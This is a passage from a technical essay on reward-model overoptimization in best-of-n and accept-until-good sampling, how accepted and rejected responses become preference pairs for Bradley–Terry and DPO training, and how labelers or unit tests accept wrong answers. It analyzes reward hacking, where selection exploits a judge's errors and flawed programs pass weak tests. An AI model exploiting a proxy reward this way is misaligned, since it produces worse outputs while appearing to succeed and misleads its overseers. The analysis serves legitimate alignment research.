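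Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in real reward models to explain the decline. They had Starling 7B, an open reward model, score 16,000 texts written by a chat model, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for texts with extreme scores but found only modest scores. Light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. If such errors were independent of quality, there should be no decline, so Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the decline occurs because the errors depend on quality.

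### Newer experiments

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale to find out how much selection a given amount of preference data can support. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and evaluated them on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt.

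They first derive a limit from a simplified model in which each response's quality is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let K be the divergence, C the number of comparisons and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. No selection method can then achieve an average gain above

σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pC)).

At σ = 1, the first limit matches the earlier maximum of 2.15 for a divergence of 2.30. The second limit depends only on data and rises very slowly. If every response is relevant (p = 1), increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises it by 37%. Once K exceeds the second limit, further selection cannot improve true quality and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. For best-of-n, divergence is close to log n − 1, so the useful number of draws grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

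The measurements are consistent with slow growth. For each proxy, Aouad and colleagues recorded the highest average gold score at any n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxies, a curve in √(log C) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in C. A curve in log C explained 99.0%, so the data strongly support diminishing returns but don't establish the exact formula. The pattern largely held when added noise reversed a third of the labels. These results still measure one model's agreement with another, and the researchers leave tests with human preferences to future work.

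Gui, Shao and colleagues come closer to measuring true quality, because they use tasks on which software can check whether an answer is correct. Their method starts from a curve Q(u), the average true quality of responses at percentile u of the judge's ranking. The average quality from best-of-n is then

∫ Q(u) n u^(n−1) du, taken from 0 to 1.

With 64 draws, the selected response comes from above the judge's 99th percentile about half the time, so a judge can rank responses well overall and still select badly. The researchers prove that best-of-n can decline only if Q turns downward somewhere. To detect this, they average Q over the judge's highest-ranked responses and subtract the model's overall mean. This difference equals the gain from accept-until-good when the labeler accepts that same top fraction.

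They calculated the new statistic for 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of responses was no worse than average. The six exceptions were all in a set of Python programming problems. There, correctness with Eurus-RM-7B peaked at two draws and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by 32. Three other reward models lowered correctness at any n above 1. Between one draw and 32, it fell by 16.5 points with Starling-7B, 17.1 with InternLM2-7B and 7.6 with Nemotron-340B. Size evidently didn't prevent these losses, and neither did the bell-shaped scores that Kwa and colleagues had found for Starling on chat text. The spread of a reward model's top scores predicted harm poorly, whereas ordinary ranking accuracy predicted it nearly as well as the new statistic.

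In a second test, four reward models picked from up to 256 answers to mathematics problems. When the models were given both the question and the answer, none showed a statistically supported decline in correctness as the number of answers grew. When one of them, Tulu 3, was given only the answer, correctness on the harder problem set peaked with four answers to pick from and was 6 points lower with 256. Removing the question also changed the input format, which may explain part of the drop.

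These results favor a moderate form of the overoptimization view. Selection alone made answers worse in some cases, sometimes from the second draw, but only with particular judges and tasks. In most cases, more draws gave better answers within the range tested. No finite test can rule out a decline with even more draws, because a defect found only in the top thousandth of responses has almost no effect until someone draws hundreds of them.

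### Average errors and worst errors

Theorists have tried to limit how bad best-of-n can be in theory by bounding its regret, which is how far its results fall short of a better model's. The bound depends on how they measure the judge's error and what they count as a good result.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that regret can grow in proportion to √n times the judge's root-mean-square error on fresh responses. The construction concentrates the error in responses that are rare but not too rare to find. Suppose the judge's root-mean-square error is 0.1, but all of it comes from 3% of responses. The error on those responses is then 0.1/√0.03, or 0.58. A labeler who draws one response probably won't see the problem, while best-of-100 sampling includes such a response 95% of the time and selects it if the judge overrates it enough.

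*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound on regret that does not grow with n. The bound uses the judge's worst error on any response instead of its average error. One part of the bound shrinks as n rises, because more draws make a top-scoring response more likely to turn up. The other part is proportional to the worst error and does not change with n. The two results are compatible, because a judge with a small average error can still have a large worst error, and more draws make it more likely that the judge scores a response where that large error occurs.

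The same paper includes a small experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model and prompts designed to expose unsafe answers. Quality fell at large n when a weak reward model selected the responses, but not when a strong one did. The final grader was again a language model.

### The reply from win rates and small numbers

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* offers the best reply to the overoptimization view. It argues that because reward models learn from comparisons, the natural measure of success is the win rate, not the average score. A rare disaster then counts as one lost comparison, however bad it is, so large errors hidden in rare responses no longer do much harm.

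The paper measures the judge by ε, the probability that it misorders two fresh responses. It proves that the win rate of best-of-n falls short of a better model's by at most a constant multiple of

n × ε × log(1/ε) + a coverage term.

The coverage term is small if the better model's responses are not too rare in the original model's output, and it shrinks as n rises. The first term, which represents overoptimization, grows with n. The paper also proves that no other way of choosing among the samples can guarantee a much better result than best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

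This defends best-of-n strongly against rival selection rules, but less strongly against the winner's curse. A rule can be nearly optimal for a given judge and still produce poor responses because the judge is poor. In the example with equal variances, the judge misorders 25% of pairs. For n = 10 the first term is then about 3.5, and since a win rate can't fall by more than 1, the theorem guarantees nothing. Choosing n well also requires some knowledge of the judge's errors.

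The paper's result for accept-until-good is more reassuring. Under a particular penalty for making any response more than a set number of times likelier than before, the distribution with the highest expected score is the top fraction of responses by score. Accept-until-good produces this distribution when it uses a percentile threshold. The overoptimization term is then ε/w, where w is the acceptance rate, so a stricter threshold increases the danger but a longer session does not.

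The second part of the reply is that labelers usually draw far fewer samples than the thousands in the experiments above. Midjourney users choose among four images, and Pick-a-Pic users averaged fewer than fifteen choices per prompt. The table shows how much pressure three, ten and a hundred draws apply if the judge's errors have the same variance as true quality. For accept-until-good, the number of draws is an average. The divergences assume no ties.

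| Rule | Draws | KL divergence | Apparent quality | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 3 | 0.43 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Best-of-n | 10 | 1.40 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| Best-of-n | 100 | 3.62 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| Accept-until-good | 3 | 1.10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| Accept-until-good | 10 | 2.30 | 2.48 | 1.24 |
| Accept-until-good | 100 | 4.61 | 3.77 | 1.88 |

A best-of-n response gets a higher score from the judge than a fresh response 75%, 91% and 99% of the time with three, ten and a hundred draws. Its true quality is higher about 67%, 80% and 92% of the time. The judge's errors remove much of the benefit of selection, but each increase in draws still improves true quality.

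In the formula from Gao and colleagues, the judge's errors can also reverse the gain from additional draws. For a judge whose results peak at 1,000 draws, best-of-3 already achieves 47% of the maximum gain, best-of-10 achieves 74% and best-of-100 achieves 95%. Stopping early gives up little of the gain and avoids the decline. For a weaker judge whose results peak at ten draws, best-of-100 loses 37% of the maximum gain, and about 740 draws would lose all of it.

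A judge's rare weakness can affect few outcomes when there are few draws. If the judge's only defect lies in the top thousandth of its ranking, it can change the outcome of at most 0.3% of best-of-3 sessions and 1% of best-of-10 sessions, but almost 10% of best-of-100 sessions. These limits do not apply to common weaknesses, such as those of the three reward models that did harm from the second draw.

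Averages can also hide which prompts involve the most selection. If nine prompts in ten have an acceptance rate of 0.5 and the other has a rate of 0.01, more than 90% of sessions will end within ten draws. But a labeler who applies the same quality standard to every prompt selects most heavily on the hard ones, where a response that only looks good competes with the fewest good responses.

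## Whether accepted and rejected responses still measure preference

A developer who turns the session about the sky into the pairs D over A, D over B and D over C is guessing that the labeler would have picked D in each side-by-side comparison. To train a reward model, the guess must also be right about how often D would win, because the Bradley–Terry model converts the frequency of wins into a difference between scores.

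Resampling until a response is good enough to accept can produce exactly the frequencies needed to measure preference, however selective the labeler is. But this holds only under strict conditions. When they fail, estimates of how strongly one response is preferred to another usually become inaccurate before the ranking does.

### When the threshold cancels out

Suppose a labeler accepts a response of score r with log-odds r − t, where t is the labeler's threshold. The labeler accepts a response at the threshold half the time, one a point above it 73% of the time, and one a point below it 27% of the time. This labeler makes mistakes, unlike the one in the running example, but the mistakes on different responses are independent.

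Take a session in which the labeler rejected response b and later accepted response a. In the mirror-image session, a came up first and failed, and b came up later and passed. Every draw comes from the same distribution, so the model is equally likely to produce the two responses in either order, and the rest of the session is the same in both cases. Only the verdicts differ. The odds that the labeler accepted a and rejected b, and not the reverse, are therefore

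[P(accept a) × P(reject b)] / [P(accept b) × P(reject a)] = e^(r_a − t) / e^(r_b − t) = e^(r_a − r_b).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, and it doesn't depend on the threshold t. If a scores 1 and b scores 0, a wins 73% of these pairs whether the threshold is 1 or 5. The higher threshold makes sessions much longer without changing what a pair measures. The pairs also don't reveal the threshold, so a developer can't learn from them whether D was excellent or just good enough for a lenient labeler.

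The same argument is decades old in test theory. In the Rasch model, the log-odds that a candidate passes a test equal the candidate's ability minus the test's difficulty. If exactly one of two candidates passes, the odds that it was the first depend only on their abilities, because the difficulty cancels. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, credit Andrich (1978) with this link to comparisons. In a labeling session, the responses are the candidates and the labeler's threshold is the test's difficulty.

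Because of this cancellation, the threshold can differ between labelers and between sessions without anyone having to estimate it. Yang and Ma (2024), in *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model*, prove the same cancellation for users who give yes-or-no verdicts on a few items each. They also point out that estimating all the users' and items' parameters together is not guaranteed to converge on the right item scores when the number of items is fixed, even with unlimited users. A labeling project that did this would have a similar problem, because each new session would add another unknown threshold and only a few verdicts to estimate it from.

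The developer can pair the accepted response with the first rejected one, the last, or one picked at random. Picking the worst breaks the symmetry between the two possible orderings of a pair. Suppose a session contains responses a, c and b, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. If the annotator accepts a, the worst rejected response is b, and the pair is a over b. If the annotator accepts b by mistake, the worst rejected response is c, and the pair is b over c. Because b over a never enters the data, a appears to beat b every time.

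A session produces no pair when the annotator accepts the first response. A prompt with an acceptance rate of 0.9 therefore yields a pair in a tenth of its sessions, so hard prompts dominate the preference data even when every label is correct.

### When the standard moves during a session

A labeler who has read thirty bad responses may accept one they would have rejected earlier. If the threshold for acceptance differs between the two verdicts in a pair, it no longer cancels out. The table shows the calculated effect when the better response scores 1 and the worse one scores 0. The last column is the score difference a reward model would learn from those frequencies.

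| Threshold at the earlier verdict | Threshold at the later verdict | How often the better response wins | Inferred score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 68% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0 | 61% | 0.46 |
| 0 | 1 | 78% | 1.24 |

Under this model, the differences between accepted and rejected responses always shrink if the labeler's standard falls within a session and always grow if it rises. If the standard falls so far that the labeler rejects everything early on and accepts anything later, the labels are random with respect to quality. A labeler can be strict on Monday and lenient on Friday and still produce valid pairs, as long as the standard stays constant within each session. If it falls gradually within a session, the last rejected response is the safest one to pair with the accepted response, because the labeler judged both at nearly the same threshold.

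The standard may also depend on what the labeler has just read. Hamilton and colleagues offer a second interpretation of the Bradley–Terry model, in which comparing two candidates is like giving one of them a test whose difficulty equals the other's ability. Suppose a labeler judges the first response on its merits, rejects it, and then accepts the second if it seems better than the first. The difference in quality now counts twice, once when the first response fails and again when the second passes. With scores of 1 and 0 and an initial threshold of 1, the better response wins 80% of the pairs from two-draw sessions instead of 73%, and the inferred difference is 1.38 rather than 1. Contrast therefore increases the inferred difference, while fatigue reduces it. The two effects could happen to cancel, but you couldn't tell from the pairs alone.

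Editing the prompt does more damage, because the draws no longer come from one distribution. Suppose the labeler rejects a long response, adds "keep it short" to the prompt and accepts a short one. If the edit makes that short response four times as likely and leaves the probability of the long one unchanged, the labeler is four times as likely to see the long response first and the short one second as the reverse. Even if the labeler is equally likely to accept either response, the short one will be preferred in 80% of such pairs, and a reward model will learn to score it 1.39 points higher.

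The edit shows that the labeler wants a shorter response, but the 1.39 points measure how strongly the model reacts to the instruction, not how much the labeler cares about length. The developer also has to store both responses under one prompt, even though the long one was generated before the edit. A complaint left in the conversation has the same effect as an edit, and so does software that switches to a different model for retries.

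### Why a perfectly consistent labeler hides the distances

Accepted and rejected responses correctly measure how much better one response is than another only if the labeler makes mistakes at the right rate. Suppose the log-odds of acceptance are k(r − t), where r is the response's quality, t is the labeler's threshold, and a larger k means a more consistent labeler. The pairs then imply a score difference of k(r_a − r_b), so doubling k doubles every score difference even though the responses haven't changed.

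The labeler in the running example is the limiting case because they accept every response with a quality above 1.28 and none below it. A response of quality 1.30 beats one of 1.26 as reliably as a response of 3 beats one of −2. Accepted responses are better than rejected ones by 1.95 on average, but in about one pair in six the gap is less than 1, and the labels don't distinguish those pairs from the rest.

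Perfectly consistent labels also prevent Bradley–Terry training from settling on finite scores. If one response always wins, moving the scores further apart always makes the observed labels more probable. Hamilton and colleagues give the general condition for finite scores, which comes from a 1957 paper by Ford. It requires that, however the items are divided into two groups, some item in the second group has beaten some item in the first at least once. A fixed threshold applied without errors violates this condition, because no rejected response ever beats an accepted one. In practice, developers still get finite scores by stopping training early or penalizing large values, but the size of the scores then depends more on those settings than on the labeler.

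Using several labelers with different thresholds only partly helps. A strict labeler separates excellent responses from good ones and a lenient labeler separates mediocre from bad, so together they reveal more of the order. But the better response still wins every pair, and the labels don't record by how much. How often two responses get different verdicts gives some indication of the gap between them, since a threshold is more likely to fall inside a wide gap than a narrow one. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't use this information, because it uses only the winner of each pair.

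The distribution of the labeler's errors also matters. Hamilton and colleagues note that for direct comparisons, the choice between the logistic curve behind the Bradley–Terry model and a normal curve usually makes little difference. For single verdicts, it can make a large difference. Suppose the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the two responses again score 1 and 0. When the labeler accepts one response and rejects the other, the accepted one is the better response 83% of the time if the threshold is 0.5 and 95% if it is 3. The threshold no longer cancels out, so a stricter labeler appears to have stronger preferences.

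I would therefore trust the ranking that accepted–rejected pairs give much more than the size of the score differences. The size matters in later training because reinforcement learning trades reward against a KL penalty, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty.

### When several pairs share a response

The sky session yields three pairs, and D wins all of them. If the labeler accepted D by mistake, all three are wrong. Each pair can satisfy the Bradley–Terry formula on its own, but together they provide much less evidence than three independent comparisons would.

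In the favorable case, there is a simple formula for the whole session. Given the four responses and the fact that exactly one passed, the probability that it was D is

e^(r_D) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B) + e^(r_C) + e^(r_D)).

The session is thus equivalent to a single choice among four responses, the model Ferbach and colleagues used for Midjourney. If the four responses are equally good, D wins with probability 1/4. Training on the three pairs as if they were independent treats D as having won three separate comparisons, each with probability 1/2, for a combined probability of 1/8. For a session of a hundred draws, the two probabilities are 1/100 and 1/2^99.

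Yang and Ma avoid the problem by randomly splitting each user's verdicts into pairs that don't overlap, so the comparisons are independent. A single split loses some information, which they recover by averaging the estimates from many random splits. In a simulation with 50 items and 10,000 users, averaging over enough splits matched, and slightly beat, the usual method of using every possible pair. A session that ends when the annotator accepts a response has only one accepted response, so each split yields at most one useful pair from it, however long the session lasted.

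Using every pair also gives long sessions more influence. A prompt with an acceptance rate of 0.01 produces 99 pairs per session on average, while one with a rate of 0.5 produces one. If the labeler accepts the wrong response on the hard prompt, the error enters the training data dozens of times.

Under a winner-stays design such as Pick-a-Pic's, the preferred image stays on the screen and can appear in many rounds. This links the pairs but doesn't necessarily bias the choices. If the user judges each pair afresh, each choice follows the Bradley–Terry formula for the two images shown, and earlier results affect only which pairs enter the data.

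Hamilton and colleagues analyze the same rule at pub pool tables, where the winner stays on and plays the next challenger. If every pair of players is equally likely to meet and results follow the Bradley–Terry formula, each player's share of time as champion is proportional to e raised to that player's score. For responses sampled from a model, the same reasoning gives a share proportional to π(y)e^(r(y)), which is the optimum of the penalized reward objective with β = 1. Over a long run, an error-prone labeler's choices therefore settle into a fixed distribution, whereas a perfectly consistent labeler would keep finding better responses.

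Labelers don't always judge each comparison afresh. A labeler who overrates a confident-sounding response in the first round may remember that impression and keep the response for nine more rounds. The training data would then include nine further wins for that response, all based on the same misjudgment.

### Pairs regenerated until one response passes

A labeler might instead see two responses at a time, regenerate both until at least one is good enough, and then pick the better one. If 10% of responses are good enough, 19% of pairs contain at least one, and the labeler discards the other 81%.

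If annotators make a fresh judgment when they pick the winner, discarding responses changes only the mix of pairs in the data. A response that would win 73% of its comparisons with another still wins 73% of them in the stored data. But the data contain no comparisons between two bad responses, so a reward model has to extrapolate to rank one kind of failure against another.

The labels can become biased if the same noisy impression decides both whether to keep the pair and which response wins. Suppose the labeler's impression of each response is its score plus a random error, and the labeler keeps a pair only if the stronger impression exceeds a threshold. The table gives calculated results for responses that score 1 and 0. These results depend on the shape of the error distribution.

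| Error distribution | Threshold | Better response wins, all pairs | Better response wins, kept pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 2 | 76% | 88% |
| Gumbel, scale 1 | Any | 73% | 73% |
| Cauchy, scale 1 | 10 | 65% | 53% |

Normal errors make the kept labels more accurate than usual, which makes the responses seem further apart than they are, whereas Cauchy errors make the labels nearly random, for the reasons given in the analysis of overoptimization.

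The Gumbel distribution is a lopsided bell curve that describes the largest of many random quantities. Assuming Gumbel errors is a standard way to derive the Bradley–Terry model, because two impressions with such errors produce exactly the Bradley–Terry win rate. Unusually, the strength of the winning impression is then also independent of which response produced it, so discarding pairs whose winning impression is weak does not distort the labels. A developer who sees only the kept pairs cannot easily tell whether discarding the others distorted the labels.

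### Comparing the accepted response with an unseen one

When the database holds only the accepted response, a developer who wants pairs can sample a fresh response from the model and label the accepted one as better. Even with a perfect judge, this label is wrong with probability w/2, because the accepted response has a win rate of 1 − w/2. The error rate is 5% in the running example and 45% on an easy prompt with an acceptance rate of 0.9.

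These errors are less harmful than they look. Whenever both responses pass, the label is a coin toss, so over many pairs the errors favor neither. What training learns from them follows from a result by Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws, the model that minimizes the DPO loss gives each response y a probability proportional to

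π(y) × (probability that y is drawn as chosen / probability that y is drawn as rejected)^(1/β),

where π is the starting model. The result doesn't require the labels to follow the Bradley–Terry model, or even to be true.

When the judge is perfect and fresh responses serve as the rejected ones, the ratio is 1/w for every response that passes and 0 for every other. The optimum is then the truncated distribution for any value of β, which is also the target of fine-tuning on accepted responses. If the rejected responses are instead ones that the same judge actually rejected, the denominator is zero for every response that passes, and the formula fails for the same reason Ford's condition does.

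For the error-prone labeler in the favorable case, pairs with rejected responses give a ratio proportional to e^(r − t), so the optimum is proportional to π(y)e^(r/β), the correct solution to the penalized reward objective. Pairs with fresh responses give a ratio proportional to the acceptance probability, which can't exceed 1. If two responses score one and three points above the threshold, the labeler accepts them 73% and 95% of the time. Pairs with rejected responses correctly put them 2 points apart, while pairs with fresh responses put them only 0.26 apart. For responses one and three points below the threshold, pairs with fresh responses give a difference of 1.74, much closer to the correct 2. Fresh responses are therefore adequate for training a model on what to avoid, but they barely distinguish good responses from excellent ones.

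Pan and colleagues also analyze a version of DPO in which the chosen responses stay fixed while the model keeps generating new rejected ones as it trains. When β is small, each training step is nearly the same as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model both ways. On AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark for following instructions, the DPO version won 37.6% of comparisons and fine-tuning won 35.8% when the training prompts came from the UltraFeedback dataset. With the smaller Open Assistant 2 dataset, the figures were 19.0% and 18.7%. A team that has kept only its accepted responses therefore gains little by generating rejected ones to pair with them.

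### What experiments show about choosing pairs

In experiments on pair construction, researchers select responses or labeled pairs from a pool by score, rather than having labelers resample freely. They then train a model on the selection and evaluate it with automatic judges. These experiments can show which differences between chosen and rejected responses affect training, but not whether a labeler's verdicts reflect real preferences.

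Pan and colleagues gave each prompt five responses of different quality, as ranked by a reward model, and trained a model on different combinations of them. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on the 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts. The model scored 12.7% before this training.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
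| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

Changing the rejected response moved the win rate by at most 2.9 points, while changing the chosen one moved it by 10.7. A further test separated the effect of the chosen response's quality from that of the gap between the two responses. Widening the gap with the chosen responses held fixed added only 0.8 to 1.4 points, while improving the chosen responses with the gap held roughly constant added 7.1 to 8.7.

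This supports resampling, since a labeler who keeps drawing improves the chosen response, which matters most in the pair. On a prompt with an acceptance rate of 0.01, two samples include an acceptable response 2% of the time, whereas a completed session always ends with one. But the pool mixed responses from several models, so some of the best chosen responses probably came from stronger models. More draws from a single weak model might not bring the same improvement.

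Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, come closer to resampling, because all their responses came from the model they were training. They used four versions of Llama and Mistral models, drew between 5 and 200 responses per prompt, and scored them with a reward model. When they paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest, as is usual, performance fluctuated or fell as the number of responses grew, instead of improving as expected.

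To find out why, they drew 200 responses per prompt and picked seven from each set: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. They trained models on each of the 21 possible pairings, 84 models in total. Pairing a response two standard deviations above the mean with one two standard deviations below it usually gave the best results. One of the Llama models trained this way won 48.2% of comparisons, about 3 points more than with the usual method. It won only 34.6% when trained on pairs of good responses, one two standard deviations above the mean and the other one standard deviation above.

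Xiao and colleagues found that the highest–lowest pairs had the lowest training loss of the pairings whose loss they tracked, but didn't produce the best models. They suspect overfitting. This fits the problem of perfect separation, where the loss can keep falling on pairs that are very easy to tell apart without the model learning much from them. The worst of 200 responses is also one the model would hardly ever write, so there is little to gain from making it rarer.

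They solved this by using the best of all n responses as the chosen response and the worst of only five as the rejected one. Performance then rose as n went from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop at the end for one model. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for two standard deviations below the mean. On a bell curve, the worst of five averages only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, so the exact position may matter less than avoiding the extreme.

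Accept-until-good avoids that extreme without any special recipe. In the running example, a randomly picked rejected response averages 0.2 standard deviations below the mean, and only one in forty falls more than two standard deviations below it. The greater risk is that the rejected response narrowly missed the threshold and the pair has too little contrast.

In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied such close pairs using human labels. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, measured the gap between its scores for the two responses in each pair, and kept only the pairs with the largest gaps. They then trained new reward models on those pairs and used them for reinforcement learning. GPT-4 compared the resulting responses with the ones people had chosen in the original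 data.

| Model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best subset with large gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

The best subsets kept between 40% and 60% of the data, and performance generally fell when the filter became too strict. DPO also improved, from 66.8% to 73.6%. These are the best results from several subset sizes, so they somewhat overstate the method's benefit, although the results for random subsets were chosen the same way.

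Lin and colleagues argue that a label on a close pair is misleading because it records a near-tie as a certain win. To check this, they had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs twelve times each. Among the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps between responses, all twelve verdicts matched for more than half the pairs, and GPT-4 agreed with the original label 83% of the time. Among the fifth with the smallest gaps, all twelve matched for fewer than 40%. The same problem arises when a labeler accepts a response just above the threshold after rejecting one just below it.

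The filtered data raised the reward models' "calibrated accuracy", the average probability they assign to the human choice, but didn't make them noticeably better at picking the winner on test pairs. Calibrated accuracy can rise when a model's scores spread further apart, even if it gets no more pairs right. The gain may therefore come partly from a larger reward scale, though the experiments don't isolate that effect.

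He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *AIR* that the score gap between chosen and rejected responses can also be too large. They had a language model score responses from 17 models from 0 to 9, then trained with DPO. On average across their benchmarks, pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 beat pairs with a gap of 1 by 1.3 points and pairs with a gap of 4 or more by 5.4 points. The quality of the chosen response again mattered more. With the same distribution of gaps, pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 beat those whose chosen response scored 6 or less by 9.4 points.

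These results conflict less than they seem to. A gap can widen because the chosen response gets better or because the rejected one gets worse, and Pan and colleagues' results suggest that most of the benefit comes from better chosen responses. All the studies that tested very small gaps found them unhelpful. For resampled data, then, a high threshold for acceptance probably helps DPO, and the accepted response is probably better paired with a typical rejected response than with one that almost met the threshold.

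He and colleagues also tested what happens when the source of a response predicts its label. In their standard mix, responses from the model being trained and from other models could each be chosen or rejected. In two other versions, every chosen response came from one source and every rejected response from the other. The table gives the average over three benchmarks.

| Source of chosen responses | Source of rejected responses | Average score |
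|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Mixed | 29.4 |
| Model in training | Other models | 23.4 |
| Other models | Model in training | 15.9 |

The last version did worse than the untrained model, which averaged 16.9 on the same benchmarks. He and colleagues suggest that the model learned superficial signs of where a response came from instead of what made it good. This is a more severe form of the edited-prompt problem, because the learned score reflects anything that makes accepted responses come from a different distribution than rejected ones. The same problem would arise if an interface sent retries to a stronger model, or if labelers gave up on resampling and wrote the accepted response themselves.

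## How often the labeler accepts a wrong answer

When a prompt has a right answer, a labeler who resamples until an answer looks correct will sometimes accept a wrong one. More draws raise the chance of a correct answer, but they also give the labeler more wrong answers to accept by mistake. The accuracy of the resulting data depends on how often the model is right and how often the labeler is fooled, and resampling more can't make up for a weakness in either.

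### The precision ceiling

Suppose each draw is correct with probability p, and the labeler accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. A draw is then correct and accepted with probability 0.9p, and wrong and accepted with probability 0.1(1 − p). These probabilities are the same on every draw, so whichever draw ends the session, the accepted answer is correct with probability

0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)).

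The share of accepted answers that are correct is the labeler's precision. It is 0.69 if the model is right 20% of the time and 0.32 if it is right 5% of the time. A labeler who can draw up to a thousand answers to a prompt the model gets right 5% of the time will almost certainly accept one, but the accepted answer will be wrong about two-thirds of the time.

Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 0.9/0.1, or 9. On the harder prompt, this raises the odds from 1:19 to only 9:19. For 90% of accepted answers to be correct, this labeler could accept at most one in 190 wrong answers on the harder prompt, or one in 40 on the easier prompt.

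*NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) derives a requirement of this kind for AI systems that generate candidate discoveries, check them and retrain on those that pass. As the system exhausts the easy discoveries, new correct ones become rarer, so if the rate of false acceptances stays fixed, a growing share of the candidates it accepts are invalid. They call this a contamination trap. A labeling project that moves on to harder prompts with the same labelers would face the same problem.

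Rejecting correct answers can matter too. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that when a judge never accepts a wrong answer, as with a proof checker, false rejections mostly just mean extra draws. When the judge sometimes accepts wrong answers, false rejections also lower precision. If the labeler above accepted only 45% of correct answers but still accepted 10% of wrong ones, precision on the harder prompt would fall from 0.32 to 0.19.

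When the number of draws has a limit N, some sessions end with nothing accepted. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for this case. If a is the probability that a draw is both correct and accepted, and s the probability that it is accepted at all, the chance of ending with a correct answer is

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The first factor is the precision, and the second is the chance that at least one candidate is accepted. The formula describes a system that draws N candidates and picks one of the accepted ones at random. The proof puts the candidates in random order, so that the pick is the first accepted one. The result therefore also holds for accept-until-good with a limit of N tries.

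The table applies the formula to the prompt that the model answers correctly 5% of the time. The last column is for a judge that also accepts 90% of correct answers but never accepts a wrong one.

| Limit on draws | Ends with a correct answer | Ends with a wrong answer | Correct answer, if the judge never accepted wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | 25% | 13% |
| 10 | 25% | 53% | 37% |
| 100 | 32% | 68% | 99% |

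Iyengar proves that with few draws, the chance of success is close to what it would be if the judge never accepted a wrong answer. In the first row, the two differ by only one point. However, the resulting training data is still mostly wrong. Most three-draw sessions end with nothing accepted and produce no example, but 68% of the examples from the remaining sessions are wrong, the same share as with a hundred draws.

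### Why late acceptances are less trustworthy

Long sessions usually come from hard prompts, as noted earlier, and wrong answers make up more of the acceptances on those prompts.

Suppose the model is right 80% of the time on half the prompts and 5% of the time on the other half. The labeler again accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. A calculation gives these results:

| Draw on which the labeler accepts | Sessions on hard prompts | Accepted answers that are correct |
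|---|---|---|
| First | 16% | 87% |
| Second | 38% | 72% |
| Third | 67% | 53% |
| Fifth | 96% | 35% |
| Tenth | More than 99.9% | 32% |

The labeler's accuracy stays the same throughout, but the easy prompts leave the pool after a draw or two, so answers accepted later are more often wrong. If the labeler gave up after one draw, 44% of prompts would yield an accepted answer, and 87% of those answers would be correct. With no limit on draws, every prompt yields an accepted answer, but only 65% of those answers are correct.

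Real prompts do differ this much. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, averages a 27% success rate per try on a sample of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. If every problem were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten tries. It actually solves 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128.

### Unit tests as judges

Stroebl and colleagues measured false acceptances in programming, where a test suite can act as the labeler. They used two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They accepted a program if it passed the tests that came with the set, then used much larger test suites, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, to check whether it was correct. For each model, they used at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and at least 50 per MBPP problem.

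The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong, and this relationship was nearly linear across several model families. For many weaker models, even the programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single unfiltered program from GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, and drawing more samples could not close that gap. Most of the effect came from programming problems whose tests were poor.

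One accepted program returned the positive numbers in a list, as asked, but also cut off everything after the decimal point. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. False positives such as this one also followed instructions on naming, comments and line length less often than correct programs did, which none of the tests measured.

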